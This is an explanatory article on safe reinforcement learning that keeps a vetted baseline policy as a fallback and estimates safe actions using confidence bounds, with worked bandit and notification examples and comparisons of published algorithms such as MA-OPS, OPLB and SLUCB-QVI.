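# Safe policy updates in reinforcement learning with a known baseline policy and estimated safe actions

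## The problem of improving a policy that is already safe enough

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner, improves by trial and error. It acts, observes a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning also limits a second number, the safety cost, which measures harm or rule violation. Often the operator already has a way of acting that stays within this limit and wants a better one.

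*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with a fictional company that earns its revenue from clicks on its website. The manager suspects that different content would earn more, but the company cannot afford to let revenue fall more than 10% below its current level at any point while testing this. The learner must experiment to improve, but the experiments can reduce revenue. The same problem arises when experiments put safety at risk.

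### States, policies and the constrained Markov decision process

A state is the situation the learner observes before it acts, such as the position of a self-driving car and the traffic around it. An action is a choice available in that state, such as braking. After each action the learner receives a reward, incurs a safety cost and moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state and action, which makes the model a Markov decision process. An episode is a run of a fixed number of steps, such as a single journey, after which the process starts again. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state.

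The constrained Markov decision process adds the limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace the model to work by Altman in 1999 and review seven common ways of writing its constraint. One of the most popular, leaving out the discount that some versions apply to later steps, is

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ τ.

Here V_r(π) is the expected total reward of policy π in an episode, V_c(π) is its expected total safety cost, and τ is the highest expected safety cost allowed. The learner is given τ and the sets of states and actions, but not the average rewards and costs or the probabilities of moving between states. It observes rewards and costs only along the path it takes.

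The baseline policy is a fallback that the operator knows in advance will keep expected safety cost below τ. The candidate policy is the learner's latest policy, which has not yet been shown to be safe. In the first episodes the learner has almost no data on cost, so it needs the baseline to act safely. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* that a policy that does nothing is a suitable baseline in many real applications.

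The baseline margin is d = τ − c₀, where τ is the cost threshold and c₀ is the baseline's expected cost or a known upper bound on it. Other policies may have larger margins, and the largest margin any policy can achieve is ρ, also called the Slater margin. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) stresses that the learner knows d from the start but not ρ, and that ρ can be much larger than d.

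### A three-action example

The smallest useful case has one state and one step per episode, so that an episode is a single round in which the learner picks one action. This is a multi-armed bandit, which Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, describe as a special case of the decision process above. Suppose the threshold is τ = 0.10 and the learner has three actions:

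| Action | Expected safety cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.90 |

We can read a cost of 0.04 as harm on 4 plays out of 100. The baseline margin is d = 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06. The baseline has the lowest cost of the three actions, so no policy has a larger margin, and ρ is also 0.06.

Action A is a safe improvement on the baseline. Action B has a much higher reward, but its cost is two and a half times the threshold. Whether the learner may ever play B depends on the constraint, and researchers use at least four constraints with similar names.

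### Four constraints that are easy to confuse

The table below lists the best policy under each constraint when all costs and rewards are known. The third row assumes 1,000 rounds with a total allowance of 100, an average of 0.10 per round.

| Constraint | Best policy | Average reward | Highest expected cost in any round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action safe | Always A | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Expected cost safe in every episode | B with probability 11.8%, otherwise A | 0.635 | 0.10 |
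| Total cost safe over the whole run | B in 117 rounds and A in 883, in any order | 0.635 | 0.25 |
| Total reward at least 90% of the baseline's | Always B | 0.90 | 0.25 |

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) requires the chosen action to satisfy the limit in every round. The motivation is systems such as power grids, where operating limits must always hold. This requirement rules out action B, so the best the learner can do is play A for 0.60. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) extends the requirement to decision processes. Removing the unsafe actions in each state leaves an ordinary unconstrained problem, for which some deterministic policy is optimal.

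"Safe" here still refers to an average. Action A counts as safe because its expected cost is 0.08, but any single play of A may do harm. Some formulations that Wachi and colleagues review are stricter and require the cost to stay under the threshold with probability one.

**Expected cost safe in every episode.** Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, apply the limit to the policy instead of the action. A policy may include B so long as its expected cost, averaged over its own random choices, is at most τ. If it plays B with probability p and A otherwise, the condition is

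0.25p + 0.08(1 − p) ≤ 0.10,

which gives p ≤ 0.02/0.17, or about 11.8%. At that value the expected reward is 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.118, or about 0.635. Mixing B with the baseline instead would permit more of B, about 28.6%, but would earn only about 0.614, since the cheap rounds would then pay 0.50 instead of 0.60.

Randomising is therefore part of the solution. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) note in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that a constrained decision process may have no deterministic optimal policy. Pacchiano and colleagues proved that a bandit with one constraint has an optimal policy that uses at most two actions, and that a bandit with m constraints has one that uses at most m + 1. This explains why the baseline drops out of the best mixture here.

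Gaining the extra 0.035 of reward means playing B in about one round in eight or nine, with an expected cost of 0.25 each time. That is reasonable if the operator cares about the rate of harm across many rounds. An operator who could not accept a single play of B should not use this constraint. Mixing with a baseline nevertheless depends on it, because a mixture can satisfy the constraint even when one of its components, run alone, would not.

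**Total cost safe over the whole run.** This condition limits only the sum of the costs over all rounds. The learner in the third row could play B in the first 117 rounds and A in the remaining 883, for a total cost of 99.89. It would stay within its allowance even though its cost was two and a half times the threshold in each of the first 117 rounds.

Efroni and colleagues separate two ways of adding up violations. The first sums each episode's expected cost minus τ, so episodes below τ cancel those above it. In the example, B contributes 117 × 0.15 = 17.55 and A contributes −17.66, for a total of −0.11. The second counts only the excesses and comes to 17.55. Efroni and colleagues could bound this stricter sum for two of their algorithms. They could bound only the sum with cancellation for the two that use Lagrange multipliers, which turn the constraint into an adjustable penalty on cost.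 Stradi and colleagues reject cancellation for real applications, arguing that avoiding one collision does not repair an earlier crash. This is surely right for physical harm. Cancellation makes more sense for a resource such as money, where saving today offsets overspending tomorrow.

**Reward must never fall far below the baseline's.** The company with the website has this constraint. Wu and colleagues require the learner's total reward at every point to be at least 1 − α times what the baseline would have earned by then. With α = 0.10, the learner in the example must average at least 0.45 a round. All three actions give more than that, so the constraint never restricts the learner, and it can choose B permanently, at a safety cost of 0.25. "Conservative" methods like this protect reward, but they protect safety only if the reward already accounts for the harm.

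This constraint applies to the total reward since the first round, so the learner can build up a budget for exploration. Each round of the baseline yields 0.50 against a requirement of 0.45, which adds 0.05 to the budget. A new action that yielded only 0.20 would use up 0.25, or five rounds of savings. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) imposes the reward requirement on each episode separately, so a surplus from earlier episodes can no longer offset a shortfall in a later one. The same holds for safety cost when the limit applies to every episode. The learner then has to control the risk within each episode, so this line of work uses mixtures instead of budgets.

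### Confidence bounds and regret

The calculations above assume that the costs are known. A learner has to estimate them, and an average over a few observations can be badly wrong. A confidence bound is the average plus or minus an allowance for that error. The allowance is large enough that the true value lies between the upper and lower bounds with a chosen high probability. It is proportional to one over the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as much data.

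Action A shows how slow this can be. Suppose the learner has played A 100 times and observed an average cost of 0.08. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for quantities between 0 and 1, gives an allowance of about 0.12 at 95% confidence. The upper bound is then 0.20, twice the threshold of 0.10. With the same average, it takes about 3,750 plays to reduce the allowance to 0.02 and the upper bound to 0.10. A real algorithm needs wider bounds, because it checks many states and actions over many episodes and all the bounds must hold at the same time.

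The pessimistic cost, w, is the upper confidence bound on expected safety cost. The estimated safe set contains the actions or policies with w ≤ τ. A safe action can stay outside this set for a long time, as A does here. Pacchiano and colleagues also use the upper confidence bound for reward, where it is an optimistic estimate. An action with few observations has wide confidence intervals, which raise both its optimistic reward and its pessimistic cost. The higher optimistic reward favors trying the action, but the higher pessimistic cost can keep it out of the estimated safe set. In each round, their algorithm picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward from the estimated safe set.

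The resulting guarantee is that, with high probability over the data, say 99%, every policy the learner runs has an expected cost of at most τ. In the remaining 1% of cases, the bounds fail and the guarantee is void. Even when the bounds hold, the cost of a single episode can exceed τ, because the guarantee limits only the expected cost.

Regret is the total reward lost compared with always using the best policy that satisfies the constraint. Under the expected-cost constraint, the best policy earns an average reward of 0.635 a round, so a learner that never leaves the baseline loses 0.135 a round, or about 135 over 1,000 rounds. Researchers look for regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average loss per round falls towards zero. If regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, a run 100 times as long has 10 times the regret.

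Low regret is meaningful only alongside a record of constraint violations. A learner that always played B would have a regret of about −265 over 1,000 rounds, because it would earn more than any policy that obeys the constraint. The comparison policy also changes with the constraint. Always playing A gives zero regret if every action must be safe, but about 35 over 1,000 rounds if only the expected cost must stay within the limit.

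### The procedure and its origins

Before learning starts, the operator vets the baseline and obtains c₀, which fixes the margin d. The learner then computes pessimistic costs from the data so far and forms the estimated safe set. It makes a limited update to its policy within that set to get a candidate. If safety is still uncertain, it mixes the candidate with the baseline, running the baseline with a probability λ, the baseline weight, large enough to keep the mixture's pessimistic cost at or below τ. It runs the resulting policy for an episode, adds the new observations to the data, and recomputes the bounds to start the next round. As the bounds tighten, the learner needs the baseline less.

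The parts of this loop have separate origins. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) proposed conservative policy iteration, which mixes an old policy with a new one to protect against errors in estimated reward. In 2016, Wu and colleagues added the requirement that a limit hold at every moment of learning, but only for bandits. The bandit work of 2019 and 2020 added a safety limit with unknown costs, first limiting the cost of each action and then the expected cost of each policy. Liu and colleagues extended the expected-cost version to decision processes with many states and steps, using a strictly safe policy known in advance. Stradi and colleagues then allowed rewards to change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. Zuo and Stradi keep that setting and add a search for a policy with a larger safety margin than the baseline's. The search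 stays safe throughout, and the policy it finds replaces the baseline as the fallback.

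## Choosing the baseline policy and measuring its safety margin

Before learning starts, the operator must supply a baseline policy and an upper bound c₀ on its expected safety cost. The bound must be strictly below the threshold, so that the margin d is positive. If there are several safety costs, each with its own threshold, d is the smallest margin. Zuo and Stradi state the assumption in this form. They note that the main earlier analyses, including that of Stradi and colleagues, took the baseline's exact expected cost as given, which an operator will rarely know.

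### Why safety in the first episode needs a baseline

*Replicable Constrained Bandits* (Bollini, Genalti and colleagues, 2026) describes the initial rounds as the most critical, because the learner has no data yet and can only get data by acting. In the three-action example, picking an action uniformly at random would have an expected cost of about 0.123, above the threshold of 0.10. Playing the baseline action would be safe, but without data the learner must be told which action that is.

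According to Stradi and colleagues, Bernasconi and colleagues proved in 2022 that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can be safe in every round with high probability and also have regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, even in a simple bandit. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) gives a condition under which the same impossibility holds for more general kinds of constraint.

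A safe policy can serve as the baseline only if the learner knows it. In *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs*, Genalti, Stradi and colleagues (2025) require that some strategy has a cost strictly below every threshold and that the learner knows this strategy and its cost. Their main analysis, like that of Bollini and colleagues, assumes that the known strategy is the one with the largest margin, so that d = ρ. This is a strong assumption, because an operator who can identify the safest strategy already knows a good deal about the costs. Zuo and Stradi need only some policy with a positive margin.

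The learner needs c₀ as well as the baseline policy, because c₀ determines how much exploration is safe. If the cost of a round lies between 0 and 1 and the learner has no information about a candidate policy, it must allow for a cost of 1. If it runs the candidate with probability p and the baseline otherwise, the worst-case expected cost is p + (1 − p)c₀, which is at or below τ only if p ≤ d/(1 − c₀). The table applies this limit to the example with τ = 0.10 and adds a third possible baseline that does nothing, causes no harm and earns a reward of 0.10.

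| Baseline | c₀ | d | Largest safe probability of running an untested candidate | Baseline reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original baseline, cost known exactly | 0.04 | 0.06 | 6.25% | 0.50 |
| Original baseline, only a loose bound known | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1.1% | 0.50 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0.10 | 10% | 0.10 |

The first two rows describe the same policy, but with the loose bound the learner can explore less than a fifth as often. An operator with a small d should therefore check whether the baseline is really close to the threshold or the cost information is just poor.

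### Where a baseline can come from

The operator's current rule is the obvious choice. It usually earns a reasonable reward, and there may be past records from which to estimate its cost. But an organisation may already operate close to the cost threshold, which leaves little margin. Amani and colleagues suggest using either a company's current strategy or a cost-neutral action whose cost is far below the threshold, even if its reward is low.

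The do-nothing baseline is an extreme case of the second option. It allows the most exploration in the table, but it earns 0.40 less per round than the original baseline, and the learner at first uses it in at least nine rounds in ten. Doing nothing is also not always safe, since a car cannot stop in the middle of a motorway without danger.

A policy from a previous deployment comes with a cost estimate, but if traffic, users or equipment have changed since then, the old c₀ may no longer be an upper bound. Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies* that a baseline taken from demonstrations, a teacher or an earlier task may break the constraints of the new task.

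The form of the constraint also affects how much the operator must know. Amani and colleagues require every action to be safe, so they need a known safe action in every state. In their experiment on a 10 × 10 grid with dangerous squares, they gave the learner a safe action for each of the 100 states. A limit on expected cost per episode requires less knowledge, because the operator only needs to know that the policy as a whole meets the limit, even if some of its actions are risky in some states.

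### Measuring an unknown baseline cost

Sometimes the operator is confident that an action is safe but does not know its cost. Amani and colleagues handle this case by having the learner play only that action at first and track its average cost. Let K be the number of episodes in the run, k the number of plays so far, and u = √(log K / k), where log is the natural logarithm. With probability at least 1 − 2/K, the true cost stays within 2u of the average at every k. The learner stops measuring as soon as

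average cost + 6u ≤ τ,

and uses 4u as its estimate of the margin.

This estimate is cautious. The true cost is at most 2u above the average, so when the rule is met, the true cost plus 4u is at most τ. The real margin d is then at least 4u, so the learner has played the action at least 16 log K/d² times. The average is also at most 2u above the true cost, so the rule must be met by the time 8u has shrunk to d, which happens after 64 log K/d² plays. The estimated margin therefore lies between about half of d and d.

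With d = 0.06 and a million episodes, the measuring phase takes between about 61,000 and 246,000 plays, or 6% to 25% of the run if there is one play per episode. Meanwhile, the learner gives up the extra 0.10 a round it could earn from action A. The count applies to one state at one step of the episode, so a process with many states needs many such measurements, and rarely visited states take longest. When the constraint limits only the expected cost of an episode, the operator can instead measure a single number, the average total cost of an episode.

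Existing records can greatly reduce the number of plays needed to measure the margin. Suppose the operator has 2,560 independent records of the baseline action, collected under current conditions, with an average cost of 0.04. Hoeffding's inequality then gives an upper bound of 0.07 at 99% confidence, which leaves a margin of 0.03 before learning starts. Amani and colleagues need far more plays because their bounds allow for noisier cost observations and must hold at every moment of the measuring phase, with a failure probability of two in a million in this example.

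The procedure does not test whether the action is safe. If the action's true cost were above τ, the stopping rule would almost certainly never be met, and the learner would keep playing an unsafe action. A sensible precaution is to stop measuring after (64 log K)/m² rounds, where m is the smallest margin worth having. An action that has not met the rule by then very probably has a margin smaller than m, or none.

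Li and colleagues avoid a separate measuring phase. The operator has to know in advance that the baseline satisfies the constraint, but not by how much. The algorithm computes confidence bounds for the baseline and for several combinations of the baseline with a more ambitious policy. As long as none of these bounds meets the requirement, it runs the baseline and collects more data.

### Learning a baseline from records

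An operator may have records of safe behaviour, such as logs of decisions by experienced staff, but no explicit policy. Li and colleagues show how to extract a baseline from such records. Their floor on expected reward can also express a cost limit if reward is defined as 1 minus cost at each step.

The method uses an existing algorithm, value iteration with lower confidence bounds (VI-LCB). It estimates from the records how often each action leads to each next state, then works backwards from the last step of the episode. For each action, it adds the immediate reward to the estimated value of what follows and subtracts a penalty inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the action appears in the records. The learned policy takes the action with the highest result. Rarely recorded actions get a large penalty, so the policy mostly stays with behaviour that the records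 cover well.

Let H be the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. Translated into cost, with d now standing for the margin of the policy that produced the records, the number of recorded episodes must be at least

n ≥ 16c²ι²H⁵SA/d².

Here c is an unspecified constant, and ι = log(2HSA/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With this much data, the learned baseline keeps at least half of the original margin. Halving the original margin quadruples the number of records needed, and doubling the episode length multiplies it by 32, ignoring the slow growth of ι.

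The formula is very conservative. Li and colleagues tested the method on a small random environment with five states, five actions and three steps, using 5,000 recorded episodes in one case and 8,000 in another. The learned baselines did not significantly affect the performance of their algorithms. With c = 1, δ = 0.01 and the largest margin possible in that environment, the formula would require about 14 million episodes. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the need for data grows than for deciding how much to collect.

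The records must come from safe behaviour, because the method preserves a safety margin but cannot create one. The theorem also assumes that the reward of each action is known, although Li and colleagues say that it extends easily to unknown rewards. The operator would need this extension for a safety cost, which is usually unknown.

### Searching safely for a larger margin

In its first phase, Zuo and Stradi's algorithm, MA-OPS (Margin-Adaptive Optimistic Policy Search), searches for a better fallback. It ignores reward during this phase and looks only for a low expected cost.

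1. The learner starts with an exploratory policy that picks actions at random, and assumes that this policy has the highest possible cost.
2. At the start of each episode, it chooses at random between the baseline and the exploratory policy, using a baseline weight λ that keeps the mixture's pessimistic cost within τ. It follows the chosen policy for the whole episode.
3. If it ran the baseline, it changes nothing and returns to step 2. If it ran the exploratory policy, it updates its estimates of the costs and of the probabilities of moving between states.
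4. It finds the policy with the largest margin under the most favourable costs and probabilities that the data allow. This optimistic margin, written ρ⁺, is at least as large as the true ρ with high probability.
5. If d is at least ρ⁺/2, the search ends and the learner keeps the original baseline.
6. Otherwise it evaluates the policy from step 4 under the least favourable costs and probabilities, which gives a pessimistic cost w. If the certified margin τ − w is at least ρ⁺/2, the search ends. The policy becomes the new baseline, with c₀ = w.
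7. If neither condition holds, the policy becomes the next exploratory policy. The learner recomputes λ and returns to step 2.

If the learner underestimated ρ, it might end the search too soon and accept a policy with a poor margin. The optimistic estimate ρ⁺ prevents this because ρ⁺ is at least ρ, so a margin of at least ρ⁺/2 is also at least ρ/2. The pessimistic evaluation keeps the learner from accepting a policy that looks safe only because there is little data on it.

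In the second row of the table above, the operator knows only that the baseline costs at most 0.09, so d = 0.01, while ρ is 0.06. Suppose that after some exploration ρ⁺ = 0.08 and the selected policy has w = 0.07. Its certified margin is 0.03, less than the required 0.04, so the search continues. But the policy's pessimistic cost is already below τ, so the learner can now run it without the baseline. Later the estimates tighten to ρ⁺ = 0.07 and w = 0.06. The certified margin is now 0.04, which exceeds the required 0.035, so the search ends with a margin four times the original.

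Zuo and Stradi prove that, with high probability, the search satisfies the constraint in every episode and ends after at most on the order of 1/(dρ) episodes. At most on the order of 1/ρ² of these episodes are exploratory. Both bounds also include logarithmic terms and factors for episode length and the numbers of states and actions.

The second bound follows from adding up the gaps between the optimistic and certified margins over the exploratory episodes. While the search continues, the certified margin is below ρ⁺/2, so each gap is more than ρ/2, and the total after n exploratory episodes is more than nρ/2. But each exploratory episode supplies data that tends to narrow the gap, and Zuo and Stradi show that the total can grow only in proportion to √n. Together, these two limits imply that n is at most some multiple of 1/ρ².

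The original margin d affects how many baseline episodes the learner runs between exploratory ones. If an exploratory policy's pessimistic cost w exceeds τ, the learner runs the baseline (w − τ)/d times on average before each exploratory episode. For w = 0.40, that is 30 times with d = 0.01 and 5 times with d = 0.06.

MA-OPS is most useful when the baseline's true margin is small and a safer policy exists. If d is small only because the cost bound is loose, as in this example, measuring the baseline directly may be quicker. The time for direct measurement depends on the true margin and scales as 1/0.06², or about 280, compared with 1/(0.01 × 0.06), or about 1,670, for MA-OPS. These figures omit different constants, so they indicate only how the two methods scale. Zuo and Stradi's evidence is purely mathematical, with no experiments. Step 3 also discards all data from baseline episodes during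 the search, which looks wasteful for a practical system.

### Starting without a safe policy

Stradi and colleagues also consider an operator who believes a safe policy exists but cannot name one. Their algorithm for this case, CV-OPS (Constant Violation Optimistic Policy Search), has to violate the constraint at first, for the reason given at the start of this section.

CV-OPS runs two learning algorithms against each other. One chooses policies to reduce the safety costs, while the other sets the weight on each constraint, shifting weight towards whichever is doing worst. With a single constraint, there is no weighting to choose. After each episode, the learner totals how far observed costs have fallen below the threshold, subtracting any excesses. The search stops when this total is too large to be explained by chance or by the two algorithms' early mistakes.

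The new baseline is a uniformly random choice among all the policies played during the search. Some of the early policies may be unsafe on their own, but the constraint is on expected cost, and the average over all the policies satisfies it. The learner subtracts an allowance for error from the average observed margin to get d. With high probability this estimate lies between ρ/2 and ρ, so CV-OPS ends with about as good a margin as MA-OPS.

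CV-OPS can violate the constraints during its search. Stradi and colleagues bound both the length of the search and the total violation by a multiple of 1/ρ⁴, which they call constant because it does not grow with the length of the run. It can still be very large. For ρ = 0.06, 1/ρ⁴ is about 77,000 before any other factors. The bound on the search length would improve to a multiple of 1/ρ² if the policy-choosing algorithm had a slightly stronger regret guarantee. Even so, CV-OPS makes sense only where the operator can tolerate early violations, such as in a simulator or a closely supervised trial. If any safe policy is available, even one with a tiny margin, MA-OPS is the better choice.

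### When the baseline may be unsafe

Yang and colleagues use the baseline differently. Their algorithm, SPACE (Safe Policy Adaptation with Constrained Exploration), treats it as a source of useful behaviour and does not assume that it satisfies the constraint. Each update has three steps:

1. Change the current policy slightly to increase reward.
2. Move the result to the nearest policy within a set distance of the baseline, where distance measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ.
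3. Move that result to the nearest policy that appears to satisfy the cost limit.

The allowed distance in the second step starts small. SPACE increases it whenever the latest policy has a higher cost or a lower reward than the one before. The size of the increase depends on the square of the gap between the policy's cost and the threshold. If the baseline is unsafe, the region around it may contain no safe policy at first. Yang and colleagues prove that a large enough increase makes the region overlap with the set of safe policies, but they do not guarantee that the region will ever include the best safe policy.

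SPACE was tested on five simulated tasks, including traffic control and car racing. Some baseline policies had almost no safety cost, while others exceeded the limit. The racing baseline came from a human player's recorded driving and earned very little reward. Of the algorithms compared, only SPACE ended up satisfying the constraint in every task. On average, it earned 40% more reward than the alternatives, with a tenth as many violations. Baselines with high reward but excessive cost sped up learning at first, while those with almost no cost helped more later.

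These are good results for training speed, but a tenth of the violations remain. SPACE does not start from the baseline, and its early policies can break the limit. Its third step relies on estimated costs and a linear approximation, with no confidence bound on the error in either. Its convergence theorem makes simplifying assumptions and applies to where training ends up, so it does not guarantee that each policy along the way is safe.

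Mixing an unsafe baseline with an untested candidate policy does not guarantee a safe result. If the baseline's expected cost is 0.12 and the threshold is 0.10, the mixture could still exceed the threshold because the candidate's expected cost might be even higher. An operator can use such a baseline to speed up training in a simulator, but needs a different fallback policy in real use.

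## Estimating which actions are safe

Once the operator has a baseline with a positive margin, the learner can start estimating which other actions are safe. At first, its estimated safe set contains little besides the baseline.

### Testing each action separately

The simplest method treats every action on its own and admits it once its pessimistic cost is at most τ. For costs between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a pessimistic cost after n plays of

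w = average cost + √(log(1/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the accepted probability that the true expected cost lies above w.

The earlier figures for action A come from this formula, with an observed average of 0.08 and δ = 0.05. After 100 plays, w is 0.202. The gap between the average and the threshold is 0.02, so admitting the action takes log(20)/(2 × 0.02²), or about 3,745 plays.

The gap affects the number of plays needed much more than the confidence level does. An action averaging 0.04 would need only 416 plays, while one averaging 0.09 would need about 15,000. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% multiplies the number by only 1.5.

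Hoeffding's inequality also gives a needlessly loose bound when harms are rare, because it allows for the widest spread that values between 0 and 1 can have. If each play either causes harm or does not, the learner can use the exact binomial distribution instead. After 8 harms in 100 plays, this gives an upper bound of about 0.14 on the probability of harm. If harms continued at the same rate, action A would qualify as safe after 600 to 700 plays.

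All these figures assume a single check, at a number of plays fixed in advance. In practice a learner recalculates w after every play and admits the action the first time w falls to τ. An unsafe action then has thousands of chances to be admitted by luck, and the 5% limit on error applies only to each check separately. The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted error among the checks. To keep the total at 5% over 100,000 checks, each check can have an error probability of at most one in two million. With Hoeffding's inequality, action A then needs about 18,100 plays. Checking 100 actions this way raises that number only to about 23,900, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of checks.

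If every action must be safe, the learner may not play A until w is at most τ, but w cannot fall until the learner plays A. In *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024) point out that this problem has no solution when actions are unrelated, because playing the baseline gives no information about the other actions. A learner with no records of A would stay at the baseline's reward of 0.50 forever, although A is safe and has a reward of 0.60. To do better, it needs either a known relation between the costs of different actions or a limit that applies to the policy instead of to each action.

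### Learning about one action from another

Pacchiano and colleagues introduced the OPLB algorithm (Optimistic-Pessimistic Linear Bandit) in 2020. It describes each action by a vector x of D numbers, called features, and assumes that the action's expected cost is a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown but the same for all actions, so playing one action helps to estimate the costs of the others.

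Suppose the baseline is an app's current notification schedule, the safety cost is the chance that a user opts out, and action A adds one notification a day. The operator can also apply A at a lower strength s, such as s = 0.5 for one extra notification every other day. The features are (1, s), with (1, 0) for the baseline and (1, 1) for A. The true expected cost is 0.04 + 0.04s, but the learner is given only the first term.

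OPLB finds the pessimistic cost of an action in four steps:

1. It splits the action's features into a multiple k of the baseline's features and a remainder z at right angles to them. In the example, k is 1 and the remainder is s.
2. It subtracts the known cost of the baseline part, kc₀, from every observed cost. It then fits weights for the remainder to what is left, using least squares with a small penalty on large weights.
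3. It draws a confidence ellipsoid around the fitted weights, containing all the weights that the data still make plausible. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions the learner has tried often and long in directions it has rarely tried.
4. It takes the highest cost that any weights in the ellipsoid would give the action.

The last step needs no search, because the highest value has a closed form:

w(x) = kc₀ + z·μ̂ + b√(zᵀV⁻¹z).

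Here μ̂ is the vector of fitted weights, b is the radius of the ellipsoid, and V is a matrix that sums the remainders of all past actions. If each action had its own feature, V would contain the number of times each action was played, and the last term for an action played n times would be roughly b/√n, the same form as Hoeffding's allowance.

Costs are linear and the baseline's cost c₀ is known, so the learner doesn't need to estimate costs along the baseline's feature direction. For example, an action with twice the baseline's features must cost 2c₀. The baseline has no component outside this direction, so its pessimistic cost is exactly c₀, whatever the data. The estimated safe set therefore always contains the baseline, which gives the learner at least one action to play.

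In the notification example, the formula becomes w = 0.04 + s(μ̂ + u), where u is the allowance for error at full strength. Suppose μ̂ is already close to its true value of 0.04. The learner may go up to s = 0.25 when u = 0.20, up to s = 0.5 when u has fallen to 0.08, and may play A when u reaches 0.02. The estimated safe set grows outwards from the baseline, and plays near its edge provide the data for extending it further. The first extensions are the slowest because a play at strength s adds only s² to V, so a play at quarter strength gives a sixteenth as much information as a play of A.

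The radius b already allows for repeated checks. In round t it equals

b = R√((D − 1) log((1 + (t − 1)L²/η)/δ)) + S√η,

where R measures the noise in observed costs, L is the greatest length of a feature vector, S is an upper limit on the size of the weights, and η sets the strength of the least-squares penalty. The logarithm of t makes the bound hold in all rounds at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that OPLB ever admits is safe. The operator has to supply R, L and S in advance, and the guarantee fails if any of them is too low.

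The operator must also supply the baseline's exact cost, c₀. An upper bound is enough for mixing with the baseline, but here it can make the learner underestimate an action's cost. Suppose the baseline costs 0.03 and the full-strength change adds 0.05, but the operator supplies 0.04 as c₀. The learner observes a total cost of 0.08 for A and attributes only 0.04 to the change. If the change is also available at a strength of 1.5, the learner predicts a cost of 0.10 for that action and eventually admits it, although its true cost is 0.105. When c₀ is uncertain, Pacchiano and colleagues first measure the baseline, then estimate the weights in every direction, including the baseline's.

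Linearity is a strong assumption too. If the extra notifications added 0.12s² to the cost, plays at quarter strength would show an increase of 0.0075. A linear fit would then predict an increase of 0.03 at full strength, a quarter of the true 0.12, and more plays at quarter strength would make the learner more confident in this wrong estimate. Pacchiano and colleagues' 2024 paper adds a version for nonlinear costs, whose regret bound depends on the complexity of the class of possible cost functions.

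Amani and colleagues' algorithm, SLUCB-QVI (Safe Linear UCB Q/V Iteration), applies the same calculation to decision processes. The features now describe a state and an action together, so costs observed in one state help predict costs in another. At each step, the algorithm estimates which actions are safe in the current state, using the known safe action there as the baseline. Among these, it plays the one with the highest optimistic estimate of total reward over the rest of the episode.

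Amani and colleagues proved that, with high probability, SLUCB-QVI never plays an action whose expected cost exceeds τ. In 20 simulated runs of 10,000 three-step episodes, with five features and a threshold of 0.5, it had no violations. A standard algorithm that subtracted a multiple of the cost from the reward violated the limit, and a larger multiple reduced both its violations and its reward.

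The simulation was an easy test in that the noise in observed costs had a standard deviation of only 0.01, compared with about 0.27 for a yes-or-no harm that occurs at action A's rate. The number of plays needed grows with the square of this standard deviation, so the yes-or-no case would take about 700 times as many. Amani and colleagues also treated the size of the confidence sets as a tuning parameter in their implementation, so the absence of violations is good evidence for the method but does not test the bound they proved.

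### Safe actions and safe policies

When the limit applies to every action, the algorithm estimates a set of safe actions. Pacchiano and colleagues give a version of their algorithm for this case, LC-LUCB (Linear Constraint Linear UCB). OPLB instead estimates a set of safe policies. It computes w from the average features of the actions a policy may choose, rather than from one action's features, and admits the policy if w is at most τ. A correct set of safe actions never includes action B, but OPLB can admit a policy that occasionally plays B once the data are good enough.

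The set of actions estimated to be safe can grow only if the learner can approach new actions gradually. The proofs for LC-LUCB and SLUCB-QVI therefore require the set of available actions to be star-convex around the baseline: every point on the straight line between an available action's features and the baseline's must also correspond to an available action. The notification strengths satisfy this condition, and drug doses or motor speeds might too, but a choice between three unrelated web pages does not.

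Amani and colleagues show how learning can fail without this condition, using an example with one state and two actions, whose features are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both actions are safe and the first has the higher reward, but the learner knows only that the second is safe. Because the feature vectors are orthogonal, playing the second action gives no information about the first. There are no actions in between to try, so the learner plays the second forever.

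A learner can always mix an action with the baseline by choosing between them at random. Amani and colleagues use this in a randomised variant, RSLUCB-QVI, which limits the expected cost of the policy's random choice in each state. Because it can mix actions this way, the variant does not need star-convexity, but it still needs a known safe action in every state.

Mixing action A with the baseline lets the learner test A even if no weaker version of it exists. The table shows how the largest safe share of A in this mix grows. It assumes an observed average of 0.08 and uses the 95% allowance for a single check.

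| Plays of A so far | Pessimistic cost of A | Largest share of A in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.25% |
| 100 | 0.202 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.119 | 76% |
| 3,745 | 0.100 | 100% |

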